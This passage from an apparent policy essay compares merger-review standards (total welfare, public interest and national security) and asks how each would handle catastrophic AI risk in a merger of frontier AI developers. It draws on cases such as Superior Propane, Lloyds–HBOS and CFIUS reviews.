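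The developers would answer that together they could train one model instead of two. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that high training costs and low running costs push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. If the merger saved $5 billion a year in training, total welfare would be $4 billion higher after all. That saving would probably not count under the consumer welfare standard, because companies rarely lower prices when a fixed cost falls.

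Williamson limited the argument to savings of real resources. If the merged developer uses its size to get a discount on chips, the chipmaker loses what the developer gains and the total does not change. The merger must also bring the savings much sooner than they would otherwise come, because a growing company can often reach the same scale alone, whereas the deadweight loss continues. Williamson found that, at a discount rate of 10 percent, a merger whose savings are three times the deadweight loss must bring them forward by at least four years to be worth allowing. In the original example, where savings are four times the loss, the figure is just under three years. Many AI developers would expect to grow a great deal in that time.

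### The external term

In a footnote, Williamson assumed that externalities were zero. The formula therefore leaves out the clinics that an extortion gang attacks with a commercial model, just as the consumer welfare standard does. An authority could correct this by subtracting another term:

change in welfare = change in customers' surplus + change in profit − Δp × L

Here Δp is the merger's effect on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and L is what the catastrophe would cost. Suppose L is $10 trillion, another invented figure. If the merger raised the yearly probability by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 in 10,000, the expected cost would be $3 billion a year, which would cancel the whole gain in the example. If the merger instead lowered the probability by 0.09 points, the expected benefit would be $9 billion a year, as much as the customers lose. Even an authority that gave profits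 no weight would then have no reason to object, as long as it could count benefits outside the market.

Nobody can measure changes this small. Suppose catastrophes would occur once in a thousand years without the merger. Researchers would need records covering tens of thousands of years to tell that rate from one 0.03 percentage points higher. They have to rely on judgement instead, and two experts who put the yearly risk at 0.1 and 0.2 percent would probably think they roughly agreed. But the difference between their estimates changes the sum by $10 billion a year, more than three times the merger's gain. The direction of the effect is also disputed. Vipra and Korinek think concentration could ease the pressure to release models early but could also leave the economy dependent on a few systems with the same weaknesses.

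The cost of the catastrophe is just as uncertain, and it changes the answer in proportion.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Rise in yearly probability that cancels a $3 billion gain |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.3 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.03 points |
| $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output | 0.003 points |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.0003 points |

The result also depends on whose losses the authority counts. US residents are about 4 percent of the world's population. If a $10 trillion loss fell evenly on everyone and a US agency counted only residents, L would shrink to $400 billion and the break-even rise would be 0.75 points.

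An authority that adds catastrophic risk to the sum can reach either decision, because it can choose among estimates that no one can refute. Leaving the risk out is no more neutral, since that amounts to an estimate of exactly zero. Officials can make better use of the sum by calculating how large a change in risk would reverse their decision, and then asking whether any evidence points to a change of that size. Almost any credible evidence about risk would be enough if the merger had a small effect on prices, but it would take far more if the merger cost customers hundreds of billions of dollars.

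A catastrophe whose effects never end costs more than one that people recover from. A permanent loss of $500 billion a year has a present value of $10 trillion at a discount rate of 5 percent and $25 trillion at 2 percent, so the lower rate reduces the break-even rise in risk from 0.03 to 0.012 percentage points. Irreversibility can also justify delay. Suppose an authority thinks the merger is equally likely to leave the risk unchanged, for a gain of $3 billion a year, or to raise it by 0.06 points, for a loss of $3 billion a year. Approval is worth nothing on average. If the authority expects to learn the answer within a year, it can wait and approve only in the good case, which is worth an average of $1.5 billion in each later year. Approving now would do as well if officials could undo the merger later, but they would find it hard to separate two research teams that had worked together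 for a year. Delay can also do harm if the merger might have made a catastrophe less likely.

Risk aversion changes the sum only modestly unless the catastrophe destroys nearly all income. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, a catastrophe that cut everyone's income by a tenth would count for about 5 percent more than its dollar cost, and one that cut incomes by nine-tenths would count for about 2.6 times as much. As the loss approaches all income, the multiple grows without limit and the calculation no longer gives a usable answer.

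Future people affect the sum mainly if the catastrophe is extinction. Counting ten further generations of the same size at full value would make L eleven times as large and the break-even rise one-eleventh as large. An ordinary discount rate removes most of this increase in L, because at 3 percent a year a dollar lost a century from now counts for about 5 cents. Competition officials have no special expertise in choosing between these approaches, and the choice can affect the result more than everything they know about the market.

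### Canada's efficiencies defence

Canada came closest to making total welfare the law. Under section 96 of its 1986 Competition Act, the Competition Tribunal could not block a merger whose efficiency gains would be "greater than, and will offset" the harm to competition. The gains had to be merger-specific, meaning the companies could not get them in a way that restricted competition less. *Bill C-249* (Shaw 2002), a research paper for Parliament, describes this efficiency defence as unique among industrialised countries. The Competition Bureau, which investigates mergers and brings cases to the Tribunal, interpreted section 96 as a total welfare test in its 1991 guidelines.

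The main case began in December 1998, when Superior Propane bought its rival ICG Propane. The merger created a near-monopoly and, on Shaw's account, would raise prices by nearly 10 percent for customers, mostly lower-income rural households and small businesses. The Bureau abandoned its own guidelines and asked the Tribunal to dissolve the merger. The Federal Court of Appeal's judgment in *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v. Superior Propane Inc* (2003) gives the yearly figures. The companies would save C$29.2 million. The deadweight loss would be C$3 million, or C$6 million including the loss of products and services that customers would no longer get. Another C$40.5 million would pass from customers to shareholders.

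The Tribunal ignored the transfer, compared gains of C$29.2 million with harm of C$6 million, and allowed the merger. The appeal court sent the case back because one of the Act's purposes was to give consumers competitive prices, but it did not tell the Tribunal to count the whole transfer. The second time, the Tribunal counted only the C$2.6 million that would come from low-income households that needed propane and had no good alternative. Even with that sum doubled, the total harm was C$11.2 million, and the court accepted the result in 2003. If the Tribunal had counted the entire transfer, the harm would have been C$46.5 million and the merger would have failed.

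Shaw reports that several commentators thought the Bureau could have won under total welfare too if it had calculated the deadweight loss properly. The companies had been charging well above cost before they merged, so each lost sale also meant lost profit, as in the second version of the programming example. A recalculation that included this profit put the loss at C$25.5 million instead of C$3 million. The error may have mattered as much as the choice of standard, which the parties had fought over for years.

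Shaw was discussing a bill that would have required most of the savings to reach customers as lower prices. The bill never became law, and the defence remained available. It led to a stranger result in *Tervita* in 2015. A company with a hazardous-waste landfill in British Columbia had bought the site of a potential rival, which preserved its monopoly and prevented prices from falling. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the purchase because of savings equal to half of one employee's annual salary, according to the legal blog The Litigator. The Bureau could have estimated the deadweight loss but had not, so the court gave the loss no weight.

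Opponents of a merger would have struggled to get catastrophic risk counted under that approach. The court wanted the parties to quantify every effect they could, and left the rest for a second stage based on judgement. A developer claiming $3 billion in savings would have supported the figure with accounts and engineering estimates, while its opponents could have described the risk only in words. They would also have had to show that the danger came from reduced competition, because section 96 weighed only that kind of harm against the savings.

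Parliament repealed the defence in December 2023 through *An Act to amend the Excise Tax Act and the Competition Act* (2023). In *Important amendments to modernize the Competition Act receive Royal Assent* (2023), the Competition Bureau welcomed the change, saying it strengthened the Bureau's ability to prevent anti-competitive mergers. According to *First Set of Major Changes to Canada’s Competition Act in Force* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm DWPV, the head of the Bureau told the Senate that it could still consider savings that help competition when it assesses whether a merger substantially reduces competition.

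Canada's experience is only weak evidence that a total welfare standard lets through many harmful mergers. Shaw notes that in the defence's first 16 years, the head of the Bureau never found that efficiency gains outweighed a substantial loss of competition. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2023 Canada* (2024) reports that the defence decided very few cases before its repeal. The record is stronger evidence that the standard is hard to apply, even to a propane merger. Bet and Blair (2019) found in *Williamson’s Welfare Trade-Off Around the World* that most authorities had not adopted the trade-off, although they thought its economic logic was sound.

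### Innovation and growth

Williamson's basic formula compares one year with another and takes technology as given. But a merger that slows innovation can lose more than it saves, as Williamson recognised in a separate calculation that leaves price effects aside. If productivity would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, reducing growth to 2 percent cancels an immediate 10 percent cost saving. Reducing it to 2.5 percent cancels the 5 percent saving in the programming example. In an industry where costs would otherwise fall by 30 percent a year, a slowdown to about 28 percent would cancel the same 5 percent saving.

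*Competition Policy in Light of Innovation* (Guthmann and Rahman, 2025) models these effects across a whole economy. Each industry contains a few firms, which choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research. Firms behind the leader catch up by learning from it. New firms enter, weak ones leave, and pairs of firms get random opportunities to merge, with cost savings of between zero and 6 percent. In the model, mergers also reduce duplicated research, and the prospect of higher profits from merging encourages people to start companies. But mergers leave fewer firms to invest and to learn from each other.

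Guthmann and Rahman set the model's parameters to match US data on growth, profit margins and mergers, then compared how different merger rules affect a typical household. They approximate the existing rule as allowing any merger that leaves at least three firms. A welfare figure of 1.1 means the household is as well off as it would be under that rule with 10 percent more consumption.

| Merger rule | Welfare | Yearly growth |
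|---|---|---|
| Allow every merger | 0.466 | 1.36% |
| Leave at least three firms (existing rule) | 1.000 | 1.61% |
| Allow no mergers | 1.049 | 1.64% |
| 2023 US guidelines, as modelled | 1.061 | 1.65% |
| Allow if the price does not rise | 1.098 | 1.68% |
| Allow if the price falls by at least 0.5% | 1.107 | 1.69% |

Slower growth accounts for about 87 percent of the welfare difference between allowing every merger and the best rule they tested, and higher margins account for the other 13 percent. The best rule, with a welfare figure of 1.113, also uses prices but is stricter in highly productive industries because new firms find it harder to survive there. Frontier AI seems to be such an industry.

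These results bring the two standards much closer together. A rule against mergers that raise prices is roughly the consumer welfare standard, yet in the model it achieves nearly the highest total welfare, because a large price rise tends to go with weak competition, which slows growth. The invented merger raises the price by 10 percent, so it would fail every price rule in the table, although Williamson's sum shows a net gain.

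The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. Guthmann and Rahman warn against taking the figures for allowing every merger literally, because such an economy is so far from the one they matched their model to. Their model of the 2023 guidelines also has to represent officials' discretion as fixed probabilities. Doubling expected merger savings to 6 percent changes the best simple price rule from requiring prices to fall by 0.5 percent to allowing them to rise by about 0.9 percent. *The Dynamic Effects of Antitrust Policy on Growth and Welfare* (Cavenaile, Celik and Tian, 2021) also finds that antitrust policy raises growth and welfare, but by far less. In its model, abolishing merger control reduces growth by 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.25 in the newer model. Guthmann and Rahman attribute the gap partly to the earlier model's assumption that authorities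 approve 99.1 percent of mergers, which ignores the mergers that companies never propose because they expect authorities to block them.

Neither model includes the possibility of a catastrophe. Both treat faster innovation as a benefit, which is reasonable for most industries. But if faster progress in AI raised the yearly probability of a disaster, part of the growth that accounts for most of the welfare in Guthmann and Rahman's results would bring a risk they do not count, and the case for a strict merger policy would be somewhat weaker.

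### Who gains, and whether a saving is a benefit

Critics object that a total welfare standard lets a company take money from its customers as long as it saves a smaller amount somewhere else. The transfer is usually much larger than the deadweight loss (eight times as large in the programming example), so even a modest preference for customers can reverse the decision. In that example, the merger fails if a dollar lost by a customer counts for more than $1.33 gained by a shareholder. The corresponding figure in Superior Propane was about $1.50, assuming customers bore all of the deadweight loss.

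Williamson replied that taxes and public spending are better tools for sharing income, so merger policy should maximize total welfare. That works if a government compensates the losers, but no one compensated the propane customers. Guthmann and Rahman reply instead that when they count only the welfare of households that live on wages, the best simple price rule requires prices to fall by 0.75 percent rather than 0.5 percent. If growth matters as much as they find, workers and owners want nearly the same merger policy. Neither reply covers a catastrophe, because no tax system can compensate people who have died.

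Glick, Lozada and colleagues (2024) reject the sum itself in *The Horizontal Merger Efficiency Fallacy*, arguing that antitrust lawyers have confused efficiency with lower business costs. A company can cut costs by firing people who then earn less elsewhere, or by polluting more, but neither necessarily makes society better off. Economists normally call a change efficient if it helps someone and harms no one, and almost no merger meets that test. Glick and colleagues add that total surplus measures welfare only under extreme conditions, such as when the market is tiny and every other market is perfectly competitive.

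The pollution argument is a good reason to add a term for external harm, but it doesn't show that the sum is useless. Once the authority subtracts the harm to the clinics, for example, dropping the screening for criminal use counts as a loss. It can also subtract the wages that dismissed workers lose and cannot replace elsewhere. The point about tiny markets is harder to answer. Vipra and Korinek think the market for these models could eventually cover the whole economy. A merger in that market could change wages and prices almost everywhere, and a calculation based on one product would miss most of those effects.

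Like the New Brandeis school, Glick and colleagues want authorities to look instead at the political and social goals Congress had when it passed the antitrust laws. This would avoid putting a dollar value on things that people do not buy and sell. But an authority would still have to decide how large a price increase customers should accept for progress toward one of those goals, and would have no common unit in which to explain its decision.

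## The public interest standard

Under a public interest standard, an authority or minister weighs a deal's effects on people as citizens, even if they do not affect what customers pay. Supporters argue that a review limited to customers will miss these effects however well officials carry it out. The standard's goals might include varied news sources, secure jobs or sound banks, and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe could be another. The goals have no common unit, but the standard makes a named person or body responsible for comparing them.

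A public goal can justify approving a merger that harms competition, or blocking one that does not. Existing systems differ in which of these they allow and in who makes the final decision.

| System | Who weighs the public interest | Can it save a merger that harms competition? | Can it stop one that does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Enterprise Act 2002 | A minister | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa, section 12A | Competition authorities and courts | Yes | Yes |
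| Germany, ministerial authorisation | A minister | Yes | No |
| US communications regulator | Its commissioners | Only for the regulator's own approval | Yes |
| EU, Article 21(4) | National governments, supervised by the Commission | No | Yes |

### Four national designs

The UK once had a much looser test. An OECD paper says that even after competition became the main concern of UK merger control, ministers sent a few deals for investigation on other grounds, and companies found it hard to predict which. The Enterprise Act 2002 made competition the normal test and limited ministers to grounds listed in section 58. These now cover the media, the stability of the financial system and the capacity to deal with public health emergencies. National security was also a ground until 2022, when a separate investment screening law replaced it.

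A minister starts the process by giving the CMA an intervention notice that names the public interest ground. The CMA reports on competition, and in media cases the communications regulator, Ofcom, reports on the public interest. The minister can then clear the deal, accept promises from the companies or order an in-depth investigation. If there is an investigation, the minister also makes the final decision after it. The minister must accept the CMA's findings on competition but can decide that a listed ground outweighs them. The Culture Secretary recently used the power to intervene in a bid for the Telegraph newspapers by the owner of the Daily Mail, according to *Press Ownership*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

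Ministers can also add to the list, and can name a ground that is not yet on it if Parliament approves the addition soon afterwards. They added financial stability in 2008 and, as the law firm Browne Jacobson describes, public health emergencies in June 2020. Westminster Brief's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Amendment of Section 58 Considerations) Order 2025* (2025) records that in July 2025 the government asked the House of Lords to approve a further change, extending grounds written for newspapers to news media more generally.

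South Africa gives the decision to its competition authorities. Section 12A of the Competition Act lists five matters:

- the effect on an industrial sector or region;
- employment;
- the ability of small businesses, and of firms owned by historically disadvantaged people, to enter and grow in the market;
- the ability of national industries to compete abroad;
- a wider spread of ownership, especially among historically disadvantaged people and workers.

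Officials must assess these factors in every merger, whatever they find about competition. The Competition Commission investigates, an independent tribunal decides the large cases, and companies can appeal to a specialist court. Ministers can argue before the tribunal but cannot overrule it.

When the US retailer Walmart bought control of the South African chain Massmart in 2011, the dispute was about jobs and local suppliers. Nobody found a serious competition problem, because Walmart had no shops in the country. The tribunal approved the deal with conditions, and three ministers challenged the decision. In 2012 the appeal court let the merger stand but ordered Massmart to take back 503 dismissed workers. The court also raised a fund for local suppliers from 100 million to 240 million rand.

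Germany considers the public interest only after its competition authority has prohibited a merger. The companies can then ask the economics minister to authorise it on the grounds that its benefits to the whole economy, or an overriding public interest, outweigh the harm to competition. The Monopolies Commission, an independent panel of experts, first publishes an opinion, which the minister may reject. Since 1973 companies have made a little over twenty applications, and ministers have granted roughly ten.

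The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can approve the transfer of a broadcasting or telecommunications licence only if it finds that the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The companies carry the burden of proof, and the commissioners can consider competition and matters such as diversity of viewpoints and local news. FCC approval does not stop the antitrust agencies from suing. Because the test depends on a licence, it would not normally apply to a merger of two AI developers.

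### Article 21(4) and the new EU guidance

The European Commission has the sole power to review large mergers under EU competition law, but Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states act against such a merger to protect other legitimate interests. States may act without prior approval to protect public security, media plurality and prudential rules (the rules that keep banks and insurers sound). For a measure that protects any other interest, they must notify the Commission and wait for its decision, which is due within 25 working days of a complete notification. In a case about a British water company, the Commission accepted both the supply of a vital service and consumer protection as legitimate interests.

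National governments can use this power to stop or burden a deal but not to rescue one that the Commission has prohibited. They mostly use it against deals the Commission does not object to. The Commission approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

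On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines for deals notified after 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they include the Commission's first general guidance on when states may intervene in mergers that raise no competition problem. The European Commission (2026) had published a draft on 30 April, and the business group ERT (2026) responded to the consultation with a copy of the draft that included its proposed edits.

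The draft puts the burden of proof on the state. A government relying on public security must show a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". It may not use public security for "purely economic ends", such as promoting the national economy. It must also choose the least restrictive measure that works, so the Commission is more likely to object to a ban than to conditions.

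The Commission also tried to stop governments from avoiding review merely by claiming that a measure protects one of the three recognised interests. Hogan Lovells' *Merger, she wrote (Part 3)* (2026) explains that if there is reasonable doubt about that claim, the state must notify the measure and wait. Freshfields' *Where national interest ends* (2026) describes another safeguard, a presumption that companies from one member state do not threaten the public security of another. Governments have more freedom to act against buyers from outside the EU.

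This part of the guidelines responds to a series of disputes, mostly over banks. In 2025 the Commission objected when Italy cited public security to impose conditions on UniCredit's roughly €10 billion bid for Banco BPM, another Italian bank. MLex (2026) counts five breaches of Article 21 the Commission has formally established, from a Portuguese attempt to block a Spanish bank in 1999 to Hungary's opposition to the sale of an insurer to an Austrian group. Freshfields observes that states commonly do not notify the measures they take when they screen investments, so five findings in more than twenty-five years are a poor measure of how often states break the rules.

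### Lloyds TSB and HBOS

The best-known use of a public interest ground to approve a harmful merger was in the UK during the financial crisis. HBOS, the owner of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, HBOS's shares collapsed and lenders began to withdraw. Three days later Lloyds TSB, a rival that seemed much sounder, announced it would buy HBOS.

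Financial stability was not yet a ground for intervention when the companies announced the deal, but the business secretary, John Hutton, issued a notice that day in which he said it should be. The government made the necessary order on 6 October, and both Houses of Parliament had 28 days to approve it, according to TSO's catalogue entry for the order (2008). The *Enterprise Act 2002 (Specification of Additional Section 58 Consideration) Order 2008* (2008) came into force on 24 October and expressly covered cases already under review. The Act thus allowed the government to change the test after the companies had announced the deal.

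On the same day, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), one of the CMA's predecessors, reported that the merger could substantially reduce competition in personal current accounts, in mortgages and in banking for small businesses in Scotland. The merged bank would have about 30 percent of the UK's current accounts. The OFT did not accept that HBOS would otherwise disappear. It expected the government to support HBOS through the crisis, after which the bank could compete again. But the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator advised that the merger would help stabilise the system.

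Peter Mandelson, who had replaced Hutton, cleared the deal on 31 October without an in-depth investigation, finding that financial stability outweighed the harm to competition. A group of Scottish customers and business people argued before the Competition Appeal Tribunal that the government had made up its mind in September. The tribunal rejected the challenge in December, and the merger took effect in January 2009.

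On 13 October 2008, after the merger was announced but before it was approved, the government said it would put £17 billion of public money into the two banks. It could probably have put more into HBOS and kept the bank separate, as it did with the Royal Bank of Scotland, although nobody could be sure at the time that markets would accept this. The government had to decide quickly, but it did not need a permanent solution, and a merger, unlike a loan or a public shareholding, is very hard to reverse.

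HBOS was in far worse condition than Lloyds had expected. It lost more than £10 billion in 2008, and the state ended up with about 43 percent of the merged group. In 2009 the European Commission required Lloyds to sell more than 600 branches in return for the public aid. Those branches became a new bank, TSB, which listed on the stock market only in 2014. The sale restored some competition, but TSB began with less than 5 percent of current accounts, far less than HBOS had held.

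The Independent Commission on Banking, which the government set up to consider reform, reported in 2011 that the branch sale was unlikely to create a strong enough challenger and recommended a larger one. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards put losses on HBOS's corporate, international and treasury business at about £47 billion. It concluded that these losses would have made the bank insolvent without Lloyds and the taxpayer, even if HBOS had been able to keep borrowing. In 2015 a review by the financial regulators blamed the bank's board and criticised its former supervisor.

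These findings support the government's belief that HBOS was in serious danger, but they weaken the case for a merger as the remedy. A bank with losses of that size needed capital, and much of it came from the state anyway. The merger may still have prevented a panic in September 2008, though no inquiry could settle this. Ministers heard expert advice that the financial system was at risk, but they did not get a detailed comparison of the merger with public ownership before they allowed the loss of a large competitor.

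### How AI safety could become a listed ground

A UK minister who wanted to weigh AI safety in a merger could follow the same route. If two frontier developers with enough UK business agreed to merge, the minister would give the CMA a notice saying that limiting catastrophic harm from advanced AI should be a listed ground, then lay an order before Parliament. If Parliament refused, the minister would have to drop the ground.

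The other systems leave less room to consider safety. South Africa's legislature would have to amend section 12A to add safety, because the section's list of public interest grounds is closed. A German minister could treat safety as an overriding public interest without new legislation, but only to approve a merger that the competition authority had prohibited. The minister could not use this power to block a merger that made AI more dangerous.

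Under Article 21(4), France's ability to block a purchase of Mistral would depend largely on the buyer's nationality. If a US company tried to buy it, France could cite public security, provided it had evidence of a real threat. That case would be much harder to make against a German buyer because of the presumption of trust between member states, and a wish to keep a successful company French would be an economic aim. France could instead notify AI safety as a separate interest. But the draft guidance normally prevents states from adding stricter rules where EU law already protects an interest comprehensively, and the Commission might argue that the EU's AI Act does this for the most capable models.

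A new ground would need careful wording, because the UK's existing grounds do not specify whether they count for or against a merger. The financial stability ground helped Lloyds. A safety ground could likewise help two developers that promised to slow down and test more, or it could be used to block their merger because fewer independent developers would remain. Parliament could require the minister to consider both effects, so that the companies' promises were not the only evidence about safety.

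The CMA has little expertise in AI risk, so another body would have to report on that risk, as Ofcom does in media mergers. The obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it is part of a government department and less independent of ministers than Ofcom. A minister who both supervised the adviser and made the decision could get convenient advice without asking for it, so Parliament would do better to make the adviser independent and require it to publish its report before the minister decides.

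The adviser could collect useful evidence about the present: how easily users can get around each model's safeguards, how well each company protects its models from theft, how it has handled accidents, and how much staff time and computing capacity it gives to safety. It would be much harder to predict what the merged company would do with future models. Ofcom's task is easier in this respect because it can count the owners of news outlets and measure their audiences. A ground based on the number of independent developers with security-relevant capability would also give officials something to count, but they would still need a reason to think the number mattered.

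The minister would then have to compare the two reports. The break-even calculation from the total welfare standard would show how much the merger would have to reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe to make up for its cost to customers. Nobody could prove a reduction of that size. But if the minister had to publish the figure, Parliament and the courts could at least see how much safety benefit the decision assumed and ask what evidence supported it.

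### Accountability and political discretion

The main argument for the standard is that a merger can harm people who have no say as customers, such as the patients of the clinics in the extortion example. Supporters want an elected government to decide how much these people's losses matter, because voters can remove a government but not a competition economist. Their argument is strongest for choices that depend on values, such as how much more customers should pay for a small reduction in a terrible risk.

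Accountability is often weaker in practice. Mandelson sat in the House of Lords when he decided the Lloyds case, so no constituency could vote him out. Most of the merger's effect on competition came after his government had lost office. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would live in other countries and would have had no vote in the matter. Still, Parliament voted on the new ground, and a tribunal heard a challenge to the decision within weeks. An agency faces less scrutiny when it quietly settles a case or declines to bring one.

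Critics say that a longer list of goals makes decisions unpredictable. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation that generally favours limited antitrust enforcement, argues that each factor added to the EU's draft guidelines reduces the number of deals whose outcome companies can foresee. *Consumers and Citizens*, by the lawyers Solomon, Morrison and Bloomfield, describes a similar change in China and the United States. Chinese law requires officials to consider the development of a "socialist market economy", and the paper asks whether a company merging in the United States now needs the president's personal lawyer as much as an economist.

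South African practice gives the critics some support. In 2021 the Competition Commission prohibited the sale of Burger King's South African business to a private equity fund because the sale would have cut ownership by historically disadvantaged people from more than 68 percent to zero. The Commission had found no competition problem. The deal went through after the buyer promised new restaurants, more jobs and a 5 percent stake for workers. Those promises may be valuable, but the buyer could hardly have worked out from the statute what it would have to promise. Once a statute includes a public goal, companies and officials can bargain over it in every deal.

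South Africa's prohibition of the Vodacom-Maziv merger in 2024 is evidence on the other side. Vodacom, a mobile operator, wanted a large stake in a fibre network company and offered to invest heavily in poorer areas. The competition tribunal held that these benefits did not make up for the harm to competition. The appeal court approved the deal in 2025 after the companies improved their commitments, so they still had to bargain, but they did so before judges who gave reasons.

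Lobbying is a more serious objection when one politician decides. In 2002 Germany's economics ministry authorised the energy company E.ON to take over Ruhrgas, the country's main gas importer, against the advice of the Monopolies Commission. The ministry argued that a larger company would make gas supplies more secure and compete better abroad. The minister, Werner Müller, had stepped aside because of earlier work for a predecessor of E.ON, and the state secretary Alfred Tacke signed the decision. Within about two years both were running companies in the RAG group, whose largest shareholder was E.ON. These appointments show why rivals distrusted the process, though they do not prove a bargain. In 2016 a German court suspended another authorisation, for a supermarket merger, partly because it saw grounds to suspect the minister of bias after undisclosed talks with the companies.

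The FCC's July 2025 approval of Skydance's purchase of Paramount raised the same concern. Three weeks earlier, Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS, had paid $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. To win approval, Skydance promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. A regulator with that much freedom could ask an AI developer to change what its chatbot tells people about politics, and describe the changes as serving the public interest.

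Supporters can rightly reply that politics also influences authorities with a narrower standard, as the removal of Gail Slater from the US Antitrust Division suggests. But Slater's successors still have to prove harm to competition to block a deal, while the FCC can hold up a merger without doing so. Limiting the standard to a short list of grounds is a better answer to concerns about political influence. UK ministers have used their powers sparingly since the 2002 Act, and the financial stability ground appears to have been used for only one merger. But the Lloyds case shows that the list does not restrain a government that strongly wants to extend it.

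The hardest objection to answer for AI is that the standard invites favouritism towards national companies. Many governments want a leading developer of their own, and a safety ground would give them a respectable reason to approve a domestic merger and reject a foreign one. The Commission's guidance is the most direct attempt to prevent this, but the Commission faces the same temptation. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) reports that Germany and France pushed for looser merger rules. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented the new guidelines as a way for European companies to become "global champions". The United States and China have no equivalent of Article 21, so nobody outside their governments could review a claim that a merger of their own developers would make the world safer.

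## The national security standard

Governments apply the national security standard mainly by screening investments to check who is buying sensitive companies. The standard gives no weight to what customers pay. It covers an AI catastrophe only to the extent that officials see it as a threat to their own country.

### Whom security review reaches

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. Since a 2018 reform it can also review some minority investments in companies with critical technology, if the foreign investor would get a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. It considers the threat from the buyer, the weak points of the target, and the damage the buyer could do by exploiting them. It has 45 days for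 a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. It can negotiate conditions with the companies, and the president can block the deal.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has authority over a deal only if the buyer is foreign, even when an American buyer would pose the same danger. In March 2018 President Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the American chip designer Qualcomm by Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore. The committee feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and so help China's Huawei take the lead in 5G mobile networks. Broadcom was planning to move its legal home to the United States within weeks. After that the committee would probably have lost its authority over the bid, although Broadcom could still have made the same cuts.

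The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. A buyer needs the government's approval before taking more than 25 percent of a company that does certain work in AI or another listed sensitive area. Without approval, the deal is void. The minister can also call in other deals for review, including those that give only material influence over a company and purchases or licences of technology. Roughly a third of the deals called in during the Act's first full year involved buyers linked to the UK. Anthropic's small UK turnover kept its partnership with Amazon out of the CMA's reach, but the Act sets no minimum turnover, so small UK sales would not by themselves prevent a security review.

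In the EU, national governments screen investments from outside the bloc, and the European Commission can give an opinion but cannot decide. In December 2025 the EU's institutions agreed on a revision of the screening rules that would make every member state screen foreign investment in certain fields, including AI. Some national security laws also cover domestic buyers. Italy used one to impose conditions on UniCredit's bid for another Italian bank, though Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation limits such measures when the Commission is reviewing the merger.

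| Review | Foreign buyers | Domestic buyers | Who can block a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, CFIUS | Yes | No | The president |
| UK, 2021 Act | Yes | Yes | A minister |
| EU screening | Yes | Only under some national laws | National governments |

If two American-owned developers merged, no US official would have to decide whether the merger was good or bad for national security. A British minister could in principle examine it, because the UK Act covers foreign companies that supply customers in the UK. The Pentagon does study mergers of its major suppliers, but it can only advise the antitrust agencies. In 2015 it began drafting a law that would have let it review such mergers independently, because it thought the agencies were too lenient. It gave up after they objected, according to O’Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*

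Security officials in the United States can therefore persuade the Justice Department or the FTC to let a domestic merger through, but they have no comparable way to stop one that endangers the country but doesn't harm competition.

### National champion or single point of failure

People cite national security both for and against domestic mergers. Those in favor want a national champion, a company big enough to beat its foreign rivals. An article in The Washington Times (2025), for example, supported a merger of two American makers of networking equipment because US companies need scale to compete with Huawei.

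The argument is stronger for AI than for most industries because training a leading model takes so much computing capacity. Suppose a Chinese developer with state support can put 1.5 million chips into one training run, while two American developers have 1 million each. Neither American company can match that alone, but a merged company with 2 million could exceed it. The merged company could also stop paying twice for similar research, and it would have one set of models to protect instead of two.

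But the merger would not add to the country's supply of chips. The two developers could share one training run through a joint venture, or the government could help either of them buy more capacity. Takigawa and Radic want governments to pursue industrial policy through subsidies, procurement and research funding rather than through competition law.

A merger can also reduce the number of approaches a country tries. If two independent research programmes each have a 50 percent chance of a major advance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. A merged programme would need a chance above 75 percent to do better. With twice the chips, it might reach that if the advance depended mostly on computing power, but probably not if it depended on an unusual idea.

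Supporters of the second argument see a sole supplier as a weakness. Gail Slater said in a speech that PYMNTS reported, "National champions are too often national chokepoints." Laskai and Foster (2024) accept that large technology companies bring security advantages but argue that, over the long term, concentration can weaken a country's ability to pursue its interests. If the United States depended on one AI developer, a foreign intelligence service could steal the country's best work in a single operation. The government could have no alternative during an outage or after discovering a hidden flaw, and the developer could use that dependence to demand better terms.

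A recent example of this kind of leverage came in June 2025, when Elon Musk announced during a public quarrel with President Trump that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. He withdrew the threat within hours, but at the time NASA had no other American craft in regular service that could take astronauts to the International Space Station.

The chokepoint argument is much stronger for failure and leverage than for theft. Suppose each of two developers has an independent 10 percent chance each year of losing its best model to foreign spies.

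| Yearly chance | Two developers | One merged developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spies steal at least one leading model | 19% | 10% |
| Spies steal every leading model | 1% | 10% |

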